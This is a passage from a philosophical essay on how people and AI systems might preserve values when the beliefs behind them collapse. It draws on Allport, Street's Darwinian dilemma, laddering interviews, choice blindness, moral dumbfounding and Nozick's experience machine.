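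Allport's evidence is weaker than his examples. He cites an experiment in which rats cleaned their ears much more than usual after an experimenter applied collodion, a sticky solution. A month later the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them. This shows that behaviour can outlast its cause, but it doesn't show that the rats had come to value cleaning their ears. The banker who longs for the sea might really miss his youth or his shipmates, in which case the sea is still a means.

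McDougall had also asked why habits such as walking and dressing do not become motives once people have perfected them. Allport replied that only unfinished things drive people. A child who is learning to walk does it for its own sake, and adults can keep pursuing art, science or love because these are never complete.

A motive that has become independent of its origin may still not be worth keeping. Allport counts phobias among these motives. One man in his examples traced an intense fear to a locomotive that had frightened him early in life, but he was still afraid afterwards. Mill noted that people sometimes keep doing things out of habit when they no longer want to, and he warned that habit gives no reason to think something good in itself.

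So an agent can't tell where to stop from a value's history alone. A better stopping place is the first thing in the chain that she would want even if it led to nothing further, and would still miss if she had everything that came after it. The baker would want the taste of cake even if it had never helped anyone have children, and no number of gene copies would make up for losing it. The student's love of his subject passes this test too, but the man's fear of locomotives doesn't, because he would be glad to be rid of it. An agent can still use history to find things to check, such as the widower's need for company. However, the test won't correct the lion-like man, since it also starts from what he already wants.

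### Doubting a value and replacing it

Someone who learns where a value came from might also begin to doubt it, which is different from replacing it with its origin. The best-known argument for doubt is Street's Darwinian dilemma, which is directed against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good or what people have reason to do don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes.

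Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People in most cultures think they should protect their own lives, do more for their children than for strangers, and repay those who help them. We would expect these values if selection had shaped them, and chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of the same tendencies. Realists, who hold that some truths about value are independent of what people value, must then explain how selection's influence relates to those truths.

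- Suppose they say that there is no relation. Then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might get there, but only by luck. Reflection can't correct the course, for the same reason that it couldn't correct the lion-like man.
- Suppose they say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one, which is that people who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more of them. This explanation doesn't need any independent truths. It also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now think is wrong.

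Street concludes that realism is false, not that people should stop loving their children. On her view, evaluative truth depends on the attitudes people have, "however we originally came to have them". The true evaluative judgments are those that would survive when people examine these attitudes in light of each other, so the baker could accept the whole argument and go on enjoying cake.

Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, points out that several different challenges are called evolutionary debunking. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the basic idea with the example of a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe this. He shouldn't conclude that the belief is false, since it could be true by coincidence, but it is no longer justified.

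Suppose the pill's maker wanted to sell baobabs to Australian gardeners. It would be bizarre for the man to start trying to sell baobabs himself when he learned this. Yet the baker would be doing much the same if she followed the regress argument and pursued fitness. Doubting a value because selection produced it assumes that selection is a poor guide to what is worth having, whereas replacing the value with fitness assumes that what selection favoured is the thing most worth having.

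Dale and Saad consider how these arguments affect AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on appropriate values. If an argument undermined all human values, nobody could make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, wouldn't help, because our judgement that this is the right instruction would be in doubt too.

Narrower arguments cast doubt only on some values, such as self-interest or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. A capable AI might find or work out such arguments after training and change its values in response. Training it to accept good arguments of this kind carries another risk. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal feelings might go on to reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. In both cases, the danger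 is that the AI would lose values it should have kept, not that it would start to pursue fitness.

They also doubt that views like Street's completely protect values from evidence about evolution. Suppose moral truths are whatever people would conclude with full information, and full information about evolution would lead people to give up the belief that wasting food is always wrong. Evidence about evolution would then count against that belief, even though moral truth depends on people's attitudes.

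Realists have answered Street in several ways. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether her account of how human values evolved is plausible. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths, arguing that the main objections to it all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false.

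Others reply that the same argument would defeat realism about reasons for belief, a result they think is absurd. The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out this objection. It is unlikely to persuade Street, who says in a note that she thinks the dilemma extends to reasons for belief.

David Enoch's reply is the most relevant to the regress because it assumes that the end of the chain, survival or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good. If so, selection would have pushed people towards some true judgements, such as that their lives are worth protecting, without anyone having to perceive evaluative truths. According to *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, the key question is whether realists are entitled to Enoch's assumption, since it is a judgement of the kind that Street calls into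 question. But even if Enoch is right, the baker has no reason to replace everything else she values with reproductive success, since other things, such as cake, could also be somewhat good.

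## Finding out which end a value served

The widower who stopped believing in the spirit on the hill learned what his Sunday walks had given him when he stayed at home and became lonely. Suppose the neighbour who walked with him also stops believing, and wants to know what the walks gave her before she loses it. It might have been his company or the hour out on the hill. If it was his company, they could have Sunday lunch together instead, but if it was the hill, she should keep climbing it, with or without him.

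She can learn almost nothing from thirty years of Sundays about which of the two mattered to her. She thought the spirit would go hungry if nobody brought it bread, so she would have climbed the hill every week either way. When the widower was ill she went alone, because she thought the spirit still had to eat. Her two hypotheses predict different choices only now that she no longer believes in the spirit. The man who held the rite for his ancestors had the same difficulty with remembrance.

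### What an answer is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the difficulty exact. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the walks gave her company, $H$ the hypothesis that they gave her the hill, and $e$ a piece of evidence. Then

$$P(C \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(e \mid C)\,P(C) + P(e \mid H)\,P(H)}$$

Suppose she starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. While she believed in the spirit, a Sunday climb was equally likely under both hypotheses, so $P(e \mid C)$ and $P(e \mid H)$ cancel out, and after some 1,500 climbs each hypothesis still has a probability of 0.5.

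Now a friend asks whether she would go on climbing the hill if the widower moved away, and she says no. Suppose she would give this answer with probability 0.8 if the walks were for company and 0.3 if they were for the hill, since even people who love a hill don't always like to climb it alone. The probability that company was what mattered is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

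If she had said yes, it would have fallen to 0.22. Her one answer moved her further than 1,500 walks did, because she gave it when she no longer believed in the spirit.

A second, equally informative question would raise the probability of company from 0.73 to 0.88, but only if her two answers are independent. If she wrongly thinks of herself as sociable, she will give the sociable answer both times and learn little from the second. The calculation also assumes that she has thought of every end the walks could have served. People in the village may have admired those who fed the spirit, and she may have enjoyed being admired. If she gives admiration a starting probability of 0.2 and the other two ends 0.4 each, and would say no with probability 0.9 if admiration was the point, her first no raises the probability of company only to 0.52.

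Her past can still help, because her belief in the spirit did not dictate everything she did. She thought it needed bread, but not that it needed her to sit at the top for half an hour when she was alone, or to walk slowly when the widower was telling a story. If she remembers doing one of these and not the other, she has some evidence, from the years when she believed, of which end the value served.

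### Asking why, and asking what would be missing

Psychologists and market researchers use a technique called *laddering* to find out what people want things for. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, it goes back to Dennis Hinkle's 1965 doctoral dissertation. Hinkle argued that the more abstract a distinction people use to make sense of the world, the more likely it is to resist change. If the same holds for ends, the most abstract ones are the most likely to survive the loss of an object.

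Market researchers later combined the technique with Jonathan Gutman's means-end theory of 1982, which holds that people choose a product for attributes whose consequences matter to them because of their personal values. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, explain how to run the interviews. The interviewer first gets the respondent to make a distinction, for example by naming three brands of wine cooler and asking how two of them differ from the third. The respondent says which side of the distinction she prefers, and the interviewer asks "Why is that important to you?" and repeats the question for each answer. One woman in a study of snacks preferred flavoured chips for their strong taste, which made her eat less. Eating less kept her from getting fat, which gave her a better figure, and that mattered for her self-esteem.

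Respondents often have no answer ready. Reynolds and Gutman suggest ways to help, such as asking about a particular occasion, asking why other people might do the same thing, or staying silent until the respondent thinks of something. Another is to ask the respondent to imagine doing without the product. One man who liked a wine cooler after work could only say that he enjoyed it. The interviewer asked what he would drink if he had no cooler, and he said probably a light beer. But he found it hard to stop drinking beer and then fell asleep before he could talk to his wife, who had been busy with the house and children all day, so the ladder led from the taste of a drink to family life.

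For someone who has lost the object of a value, imagining the absence of the thing is more useful than asking why it mattered. If the neighbour had asked herself why the bread was important, she would have said that it fed the spirit, that a well-fed spirit protected the village, and that her children lived there. She certainly cares about her children's safety, but the walks never did anything for it, because every step in that reasoning depends on the spirit. If she asks what her Sundays would lack without the walks, she is more likely to think of the widower or the hill.

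Laddering is also biased towards higher ends. Before the interviewer asked about doing without the cooler, the man had said of a satisfying drink, "I just enjoy it." This would be an honest and complete answer from someone who wanted the drink for the pleasure of drinking it, but Reynolds and Gutman treat it as a block for the interviewer to get past. An interviewer who keeps pushing will get a higher answer, and the higher answers are much alike. Their wine cooler example ends in just four values: accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem. Nearly anything might serve self-esteem, so a person who learns only that her prayers were for self-esteem has little idea what to do next.

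Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge other limits. An interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes, and about a quarter of respondents can't produce more than one ladder. They also report that people are not particularly good at recognising their real grounds for distinguishing between brands, and conclude that researchers should be suspicious of self-reported ratings.

### Values interviews with a language model

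A language model can interview many more people in this way. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation, to find out which values AI systems should follow. Each participant picked one of three contentious requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion. The language model GPT-4 then asked the participant what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

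Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a meal with an old friend wants it to be open and wants it to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion expresses something she cares about beyond the choice itself. To find criteria like this, GPT-4 could do any of the following:

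- ask what the participant paid attention to when making similar choices;
- ask what good thing a rule or slogan was there to make possible, if the participant had answered with one;
- ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value;
- ask about somebody the participant admired, and what that person would attend to.

GPT-4 then checked that the criteria were not merely instrumental and summarised them on a "values card", which the participant could edit. The question about rules and slogans is close to the central question in functional recovery. For example, the paper compares the rule of following a religious leader's word with criteria that participants gave, such as helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience who could give her perspective. Someone who no longer believed in the leader's authority could still use that criterion.

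In the next stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the characters had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because the wiser value makes clear what was important about the other. The result was a network of 85 values with 100 links between them. The neighbour is looking for something similar, a value that makes clear what was important about feeding the spirit, so that she no longer needs the spirit.

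The interviews took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Those who started with an ideological statement felt just as well represented as the others.

These figures are encouraging evidence that people will accept such a card, but weaker evidence that the card is right. A participant who agrees with a well-written summary of her reasons may be recognising them, or may be agreeing with something that sounds like her. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the stories, which is that a convincing one might sway its readers. The participants also hadn't lost anything themselves. They were saying how a chatbot should reply to a stranger, so the interviews don't show whether a card would help someone whose old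 reasons had just collapsed.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

A good way to test whether people recognise their own reasons is to ask them to explain a choice they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to point to the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For 3 of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant why they had chosen it.

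Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including trials in which they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. They noticed slightly more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*.

Participants who missed the switch readily explained their "choice", and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for faces they really had chosen. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so they could not have been reporting why they chose. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding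 looked solemn.

Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before asking them to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or teas that smelled of mango and Pernod.

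Choosing between two strangers' faces matters much less than deciding how to live, and someone who has prayed every morning for twenty years has had more time to learn why he does it. But the experiments do show how easily a person can sincerely give an explanation that fits whatever is in front of her, which is a danger for anyone practising functional recovery. If the man who held the rite now gives a yearly family dinner, and someone asks him what the rite was for, he may say that it brought the family together, because that is what the dinner does. He would do better to answer the question before he chooses a replacement.

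The neighbour can allow for this in her calculation. Suppose that half the time she makes up her answer about the hill, and that a made-up answer is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the walks were for. The probability that she says no is then $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ if the walks were for company, and $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ if they were for the hill. A no now raises the probability of company from 0.5 to 0.62 instead of 0.73. The question is still worth asking, but she shouldn't give up the hill because of that answer alone.

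### Judgments that outlast their reasons

People can also find that they have no reasons to give. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported a study in which people judged stories about taboo acts that were meant to be harmless. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Participants said whether this was OK, and an interviewer then argued against any reasons they gave for condemning it, such as the risk of birth defects, which the story had already addressed.

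Only 20% of participants said at first that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and only 32% said so after the interview. Many of the rest ended up saying something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." This stubborn and puzzled attachment to a judgment that one can't support is called moral dumbfounding. Stanley et al. (2019) mention similar findings for other taboo cases, such as eating a pet dog. Haidt and Björklund later added that giving participants a distracting task made dumbfounding more common but did not change their judgments, which suggests that the judgments didn't depend on the reasons people were looking for.

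If this is right, functional recovery has a serious problem. Someone who asks what a value was for may name an end, find something that serves it perfectly, and still want the old thing, because the end she named was an explanation she thought of afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue instead that participants had good reasons, because they never believed that what Julie and Mark did was harmless. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable they found various parts of the story. The students were largely willing to believe that the pair would keep the secret, but tended not to believe that sleeping together would leave their relationship unharmed. When a participant in an interview says the relationship might suffer, the interviewer replies that no harm was done. She can then keep insisting that the story is false, or politely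 stop mentioning harm and run out of things to say. Royzman and colleagues showed that they could get people to display every outward sign of dumbfounding while those people still had reasons, and the participants later took back their admission that they had none.

Some participants also thought incest was wrong whether or not it hurts anyone, so an argument about harm gave them no reason to change their minds. When Royzman and colleagues took both kinds of reason into account, they were left with 14 people who had neither. Only 3 of the 14 disapproved, and only one did so in the stubborn, puzzled way that defines dumbfounding. The researchers put the real rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

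Neither side's evidence is strong. The original study had only about 30 participants and was published as a Lund University psychology department report, not a journal article. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), Cillian McHugh's doctoral thesis, noted that the study was still the only direct evidence for the effect. Course notes titled *Moral Dumbfounding* cite a 2023 paper by McHugh and colleagues as later support. The estimate of zero also assumes that participants' judgments rested on the reasons they endorsed, and the choice-blindness experiments give grounds for caution about that. Someone looking for a reason may well agree to one that an experimenter offers.

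Royzman's explanation should worry the neighbour as much as the original finding, because it concerns how people answer hypothetical questions. The experimenters told participants to suppose there was no harm, and participants went on judging as though there were. Royzman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better (or worse) firefighters. Their judgments hardly changed after the experimenters told them the cases had been made up. Similarly, if the neighbour had tried to imagine a world without the spirit while she still believed in it, she might have imagined one in which it was merely out of sight. Even after she has stopped believing, she may not quite be able to picture the hilltop with nobody there to eat the bread. So if she says she would still feel uneasy about missing a Sunday, she may be expressing what is left of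 the belief rather than a further end.

### The same preferences with two different reasons

Researchers can give two language models the same preferences but different reasons for them, which they can't do with people. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that had learned to predict text but had not been trained as a chatbot. They first trained each copy on synthetic documents about a different *model spec*, a text that describes how a model should behave and why. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by the value of affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the chatbot expressed those preferences.

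On subjects unrelated to cheese, the copy with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the copy with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents, but with ordinary chatbot training instead of the cheese conversations, showed the same tendencies more weakly, so both the stated reason and the preferences contributed to the result.

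No one could have predicted from the cheese conversations alone which way a model would go. Li and colleagues point out that these conversations also fit a model that simply prefers certain cheeses and has no further value. The neighbour should keep the same possibility in mind for the walks. The experiment shows that one set of preferences can extend to new subjects in different ways. It doesn't show how either model would respond if cheese turned out not to exist, because cream cheese still exists and both models could still prefer it.

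The experiment suggests that a stated reason can do more than describe a preference. In people, too, the reasons that parents and priests give may affect how a habit develops. A child who learns to be honest because God is watching and a child who learns it because other people rely on her may behave identically for years. If both lose their faith, the second still has an obvious reason to be honest, while the first may have to find a new one.

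Even so, the values an agent can state don't always guide it. Google DeepMind tried a similar method on a much larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, using documents in which Gemini had certain good traits. This improved the model's behaviour on most of the tests, though the researchers spent weeks getting the method to work. Their early models got better at listing the traits when asked about important principles before they reliably showed them in conversation. Similarly, a person can read a good account of what religion is for and repeat it fluently, but still behave as she did before.

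### Trying the alternatives

The neighbour can avoid some of these problems by trying both possibilities. For two months she has Sunday lunch with the widower and stays off the hill, and for the next two she climbs the hill alone. She only has to notice which arrangement leaves her missing something. She doesn't have to imagine a world without the spirit or explain why she prefers one arrangement.

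Suppose the lunches would leave her content with probability 0.9 if the walks were for company and 0.2 if they were for the hill. If she is content, the probability that the walks were for company rises from 0.62 to 0.88. The trial is better evidence than her answer, because it is much less likely to come out this way if she is wrong about herself. If she finds that she misses both the widower and the hill, she has learned that her two hypotheses were compatible.

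A trial can mislead her too. She may feel restless on the first Sundays only because she has broken a habit, and two months may not be long enough to miss something she needed once a year. The woman who lost her faith could not test everything her soul did for her this way, since she can't try out an afterlife. The neighbour may also come to love the lunches during the trial, as Allport's student came to love the subject he had picked for its convenient hour. Her contentment would then no longer be good evidence of what the walks gave her.

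## Whether anything that does the same job is good enough: the experience machine

Suppose the neighbour's trial convinces her that the walks were for company, and then the widower moves away. She could look for someone else to spend Sundays with, hire an actor to play the widower, or take a pill that stops her feeling lonely. If the job of the walks was to keep her from feeling alone, all three would do it, but most people would think the actor and the pill poor substitutes for a friend.

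This suggests a general objection to functional recovery:

1. If filling a lost object's role is enough to preserve the value, then anything that fills the role preserves the value as well as anything else does.
2. Some things that fill the role are plainly not as good as others.
3. So filling the role is not enough to preserve the value.

The objection is about *substitutability*. A thing is substitutable if anything that does the same job can replace it without loss. Many things people value are substitutable. The man who stopped believing in his ancestors still needs a harvest, and if a pump and a canal would water his field equally well, he can choose either. The problem arises with ends that depend on what a thing is as well as on what it does.

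A defender of this view has to deny that some things that do the job are worse than others. He can say that the actor is as good as the friend, or that the actor never did the job, because having company takes more than feeling that you have it.

### Three machines

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) is the best-known test of the idea that only feelings matter. Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience she likes. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. She doesn't know about the tank while she is in it. Nobody needs her outside, because everyone else can plug in too.

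Nozick thought people would refuse to spend their lives in the machine, and he gave three reasons. They want to do things, not just to have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty. And the machine limits them to a world no deeper than people can construct.

Nozick then invented two more machines to supply what the experience machine leaves out. A *transformation machine* makes people brave, kind or whatever else they want to be. He was sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine for good, so something was still missing, perhaps making a difference to the world. He therefore added a *result machine*, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. If she would have founded a hospital, the hospital appears and real patients recover in it,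 though she hasn't founded it. Nozick was most disturbed that these machines live people's lives for them, and he suggested that people want to "live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

Nozick describes the job more fully for each new machine. Someone who practises functional recovery does much the same when she describes a role, imagines something that fills it, and notices what she would still miss. Nozick wondered whether it was a mistake to keep looking for further functions that machines could not perform, and if it is, functional recovery makes the same mistake.

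The experience machine should be especially tempting to someone in an ontological crisis, because it can return the lost object. The man who gave up the rite could sit at the table with his great-great-grandparents again, and since he would forget having entered the machine, he would believe in them again. No family dinner could reproduce the feeling of the rite as well. But the person in Wentworth's example wants ghosts to be happy, and the machine would only make this person think that they are.

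### Feelings as the real core values

Some writers think our values served our feelings all along. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, treats human values as concepts that group together situations in which people have received rewards. One of his examples comes from American law, which used to hold that a landowner controlled everything above the land. After aeroplanes were invented, this would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. On his reading, people changed their concept of owning land so that it kept serving their other values.

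In a later online comment on ontological crises, he said he suspected that the real core values are feelings, such as feeling loved or despised, safe or threatened, competent or useless. Babies have an innate drive to make their caregivers smile, and he guesses that their simple detector of smiles grows into an elaborate sense of what being loved involves. People's world models help them predict how to get more of the good feelings. Most ontological crises leave the core values alone because they don't change how the brain computes the feelings. The exception is when someone examines her own mind closely enough to upset the assumptions behind those values.

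If he is right, the woman who stopped believing in souls has kept her real core values, and she has an easy rule for tracing any other value, which is to stop when she reaches a feeling. But the experience machine would then be the ideal source of everything she valued, better than her brother or her church.

He does mention one reason for feelings to match the facts, which is that it would be dangerous if people could talk themselves into feeling loved while everyone was planning to kill them. That danger may explain why human brains make such self-deception difficult, but it gives a person no reason to leave a tank in which she is perfectly safe.

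A better reply is that what a mechanism in the brain pursues may differ from what the person wants, just as the baker doesn't want what natural selection favoured. A driver watches the fuel gauge, but he wants petrol in the tank, not a needle pointing to "full". In a later version of his argument (1989), Nozick described a happy man who never finds out that his friends laugh at his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for their child. The man takes pleasure in his family because he thinks they love him, and he wants them to love him, not just to go on thinking so.

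In an earlier comment in the same discussion, Sotala also doubted that people usually come to value new things for their own sake. An athlete may feel that sport is part of who she is, but if an injury ended her career, she could eventually build another identity. Sotala takes this to show that sport was a means to something deeper, contrary to Allport's view that means can turn into independent ends. But widows often build new lives too, which doesn't show that they loved their husbands only as a means to a feeling.

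A short essay, *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, goes further and reduces all values to *valence*, how good or bad an experience feels. It argues that people's values began as rules of thumb that reliably improved valence, and that anything else a person ultimately values is either a means to somebody's valence or the result of a process without feelings changing that person's values. Its author presents it as a rough set of claims written on a whim, not a full refutation of opposing views.

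Since the essay counts everyone's experience, its view could imply that a mother should not enter the machine while her child is unhappy outside. It gives less reason to reject the neighbour's pill, though one reason might be the next lonely person she would have befriended. If everyone could enter a machine, it would give no reason to object. The essay also treats values that come from a process without feelings as suspect. But natural selection has no feelings, and it is largely responsible for people's dislike of pain. If that origin discredits other final values, it discredits valence as well.

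### How many people would plug in

Nozick relied on his readers' agreement, and for decades philosophers treated his argument as a decisive refutation of hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person who lives it. More recently, experimenters have asked whether people refuse the machine because they value reality. The main alternative explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

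In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment by asking people to imagine that they were already in an experience machine. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that there has been a mistake and your brain has been in the machine all your life, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. According to Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 87% preferred to stay in the machine when their real life would be in a maximum security prison, and 50% when it would be the life of a millionaire in Monaco.

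The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* states that only 13% of people chose reality when De Brigard reversed the scenario. That figure matches the prison version, which gave people an obvious reason to stay in the machine, so the Monaco figure is more informative. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that they may also be averse to risk.

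His scenario is close to an ontological crisis, since the student has to imagine that the world she cares about was an illusion. Half of the Monaco group would have kept the illusion, but that was only about a dozen students. As Rowland points out, the reversal also makes status quo bias favour the machine instead of removing the bias.

Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias altogether in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). When he gave 79 people the original scenario, only 16% would plug in. He then asked 82 people what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. Of these, 54.5% chose the machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the rise of about 40 points between three changes.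 Removing irrelevant details from the scenario added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and balancing the status quo added 12, so status quo bias on its own accounts for less than a third of the rise.

Some of the refusals were also poor evidence that people value reality, because those people had ignored the rules of the scenario. For example, about a third of those who refused the original machine doubted that it would work as promised. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the claim that training makes philosophers immune to such biases. In that research, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the other people who did.

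Rowland objected that Boris's choice was still not a fair test, because his life in the machine would be much more enjoyable. To put this in symbols, let $h_M$ be the pleasure of life in the machine and $h_R$ the pleasure of real life, and let $r$ be whatever extra value a person gives to living in reality. The person prefers the machine when

$$h_M > h_R + r$$

If $h_M$ is far greater than $h_R$, someone who chooses the machine may still value reality, just not as much as the extra pleasure. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally pleasant, so anyone with a positive $r$ should choose reality. Of 81 people, 73 did. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or assumed that life in the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

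The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People with no preference would also have divided about evenly between the boxes. A more serious problem is that when the pleasure is equal, people lose no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. The study is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some value, but not that they give it much.

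Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. In their study, 29% of people accepted a short version of the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The pill changes only how people feel, so they still see their real friends and do their real work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice is then between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, not between pleasure and reality. The result suggests that about half of people would accept feelings that don't fit the facts, but it doesn't show that they would take the pill in place of a friend.

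### What the experiments leave standing

Together these results seriously weaken the claim that nearly everyone would refuse the machine whatever it offered, and with it the standard refutation of hedonism. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used the results this way. The results weaken the objection to functional recovery less, because the two arguments depend on different premises.

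In an argument about well-being, the only relevant reasons for refusing the machine are those about the person's own good, so experimenters treated answers such as "I can't because I have responsibilities to others" as mistakes. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar complaint about comparisons between two equally pleasant lives, since the real life also does some good in the world and people may be counting that in its favor. But the woman who lost her faith wants to keep everything she valued, including her responsibilities to other people. If she would refuse the machine for her brother's sake, her refusal is a reason to think the machine is a bad substitute.

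The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that reality isn't valuable just because most people value it. This matters for the question of what makes a life good, but functional recovery is meant only to preserve what an agent already values, so the surveys are more relevant to it. They also show that people differ. In Weijers's survey of 140 Americans, 42% said they would accept a permanent place in a machine. If some of them value only their experiences, functional recovery gives them no reason to refuse. Nozick would have said they were missing something, because he held that a connection with reality matters whether or not people want it.

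### Thin and thick descriptions of a role

The main reply is that the objection describes the role too thinly. The neighbour wanted company rather than the feeling of it, and company requires somebody to be there. The pill and the experience machine don't provide anyone, so they don't fill the role, and their faults don't count against functional recovery.

The strategy seems to yield either a bad carrier or none, depending on how much the description includes. If the description mentions only effects that almost anything could produce, such as a warm feeling on Sundays, bad substitutes will fit it. If it mentions everything the agent cared about in the lost object, only that object can fit it, and the object doesn't exist.

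We can treat a description $D$ as a list of conditions, and $F(D)$ as the set of everything in the new world model that meets them all. Adding a condition can remove things from $F(D)$ but never add any. So the agent can start with only a few conditions and add more one at a time until $F(D)$ contains no bad substitutes. She succeeds if $F(D)$ still contains something at that point.

The set may not be empty by then. If her new world model contains even one good substitute, and she can state how it differs from every bad one, a suitable description exists. The dilemma is therefore a real problem for functional recovery only where the new world model contains nothing good enough.

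The agent can cheat, though, by adding a condition to exclude each bad substitute someone points out and claiming the condition was part of the role all along. Her description of the role would just record which substitutes she likes, so it couldn't help her choose between them. She can guard against this by writing the description before she looks at the candidates, then trying it on cases she didn't have in mind. If it gives answers she can't accept, she has described the role wrongly.

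### A middle description of friendship

A retired teacher has exchanged letters for ten years with Anna, a lighthouse keeper's daughter. He then learns that Anna does not exist, and that three clerks at a subscription company have taken turns writing her letters. He could describe his loss in several ways.

A thin description of what the teacher valued is getting letters that made him feel understood. The clerks could keep supplying those, and so could an experience machine. A very thick description is being friends with Anna, who grew up in a lighthouse and was afraid of the sea, and nobody fits that. Between the two, he could say he valued having a friend, meaning a real person who knows him, cares how his life goes and lets him care in return. The clerks don't fit this description because they wrote for wages, and the machine doesn't because there is nobody in it. The people around Nozick's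 deceived man were real but didn't care about him, so they don't fit either. The man who plays chess with the teacher on Thursdays might fit it.

The teacher can test this description on another of Nozick's cases, in which everyone he cares about floats in the same tank and the machine gives each of them a matching part of one illusion. His friends are real people who know him and respond to him, so under the description this is friendship. Nozick thought a shared machine might be less objectionable than a private one, but still objectionable, because people want both the sharing and the reality. Counting this as friendship is sensible, because two friends in the tank would still have each other, although the cottage they had built together would not exist.

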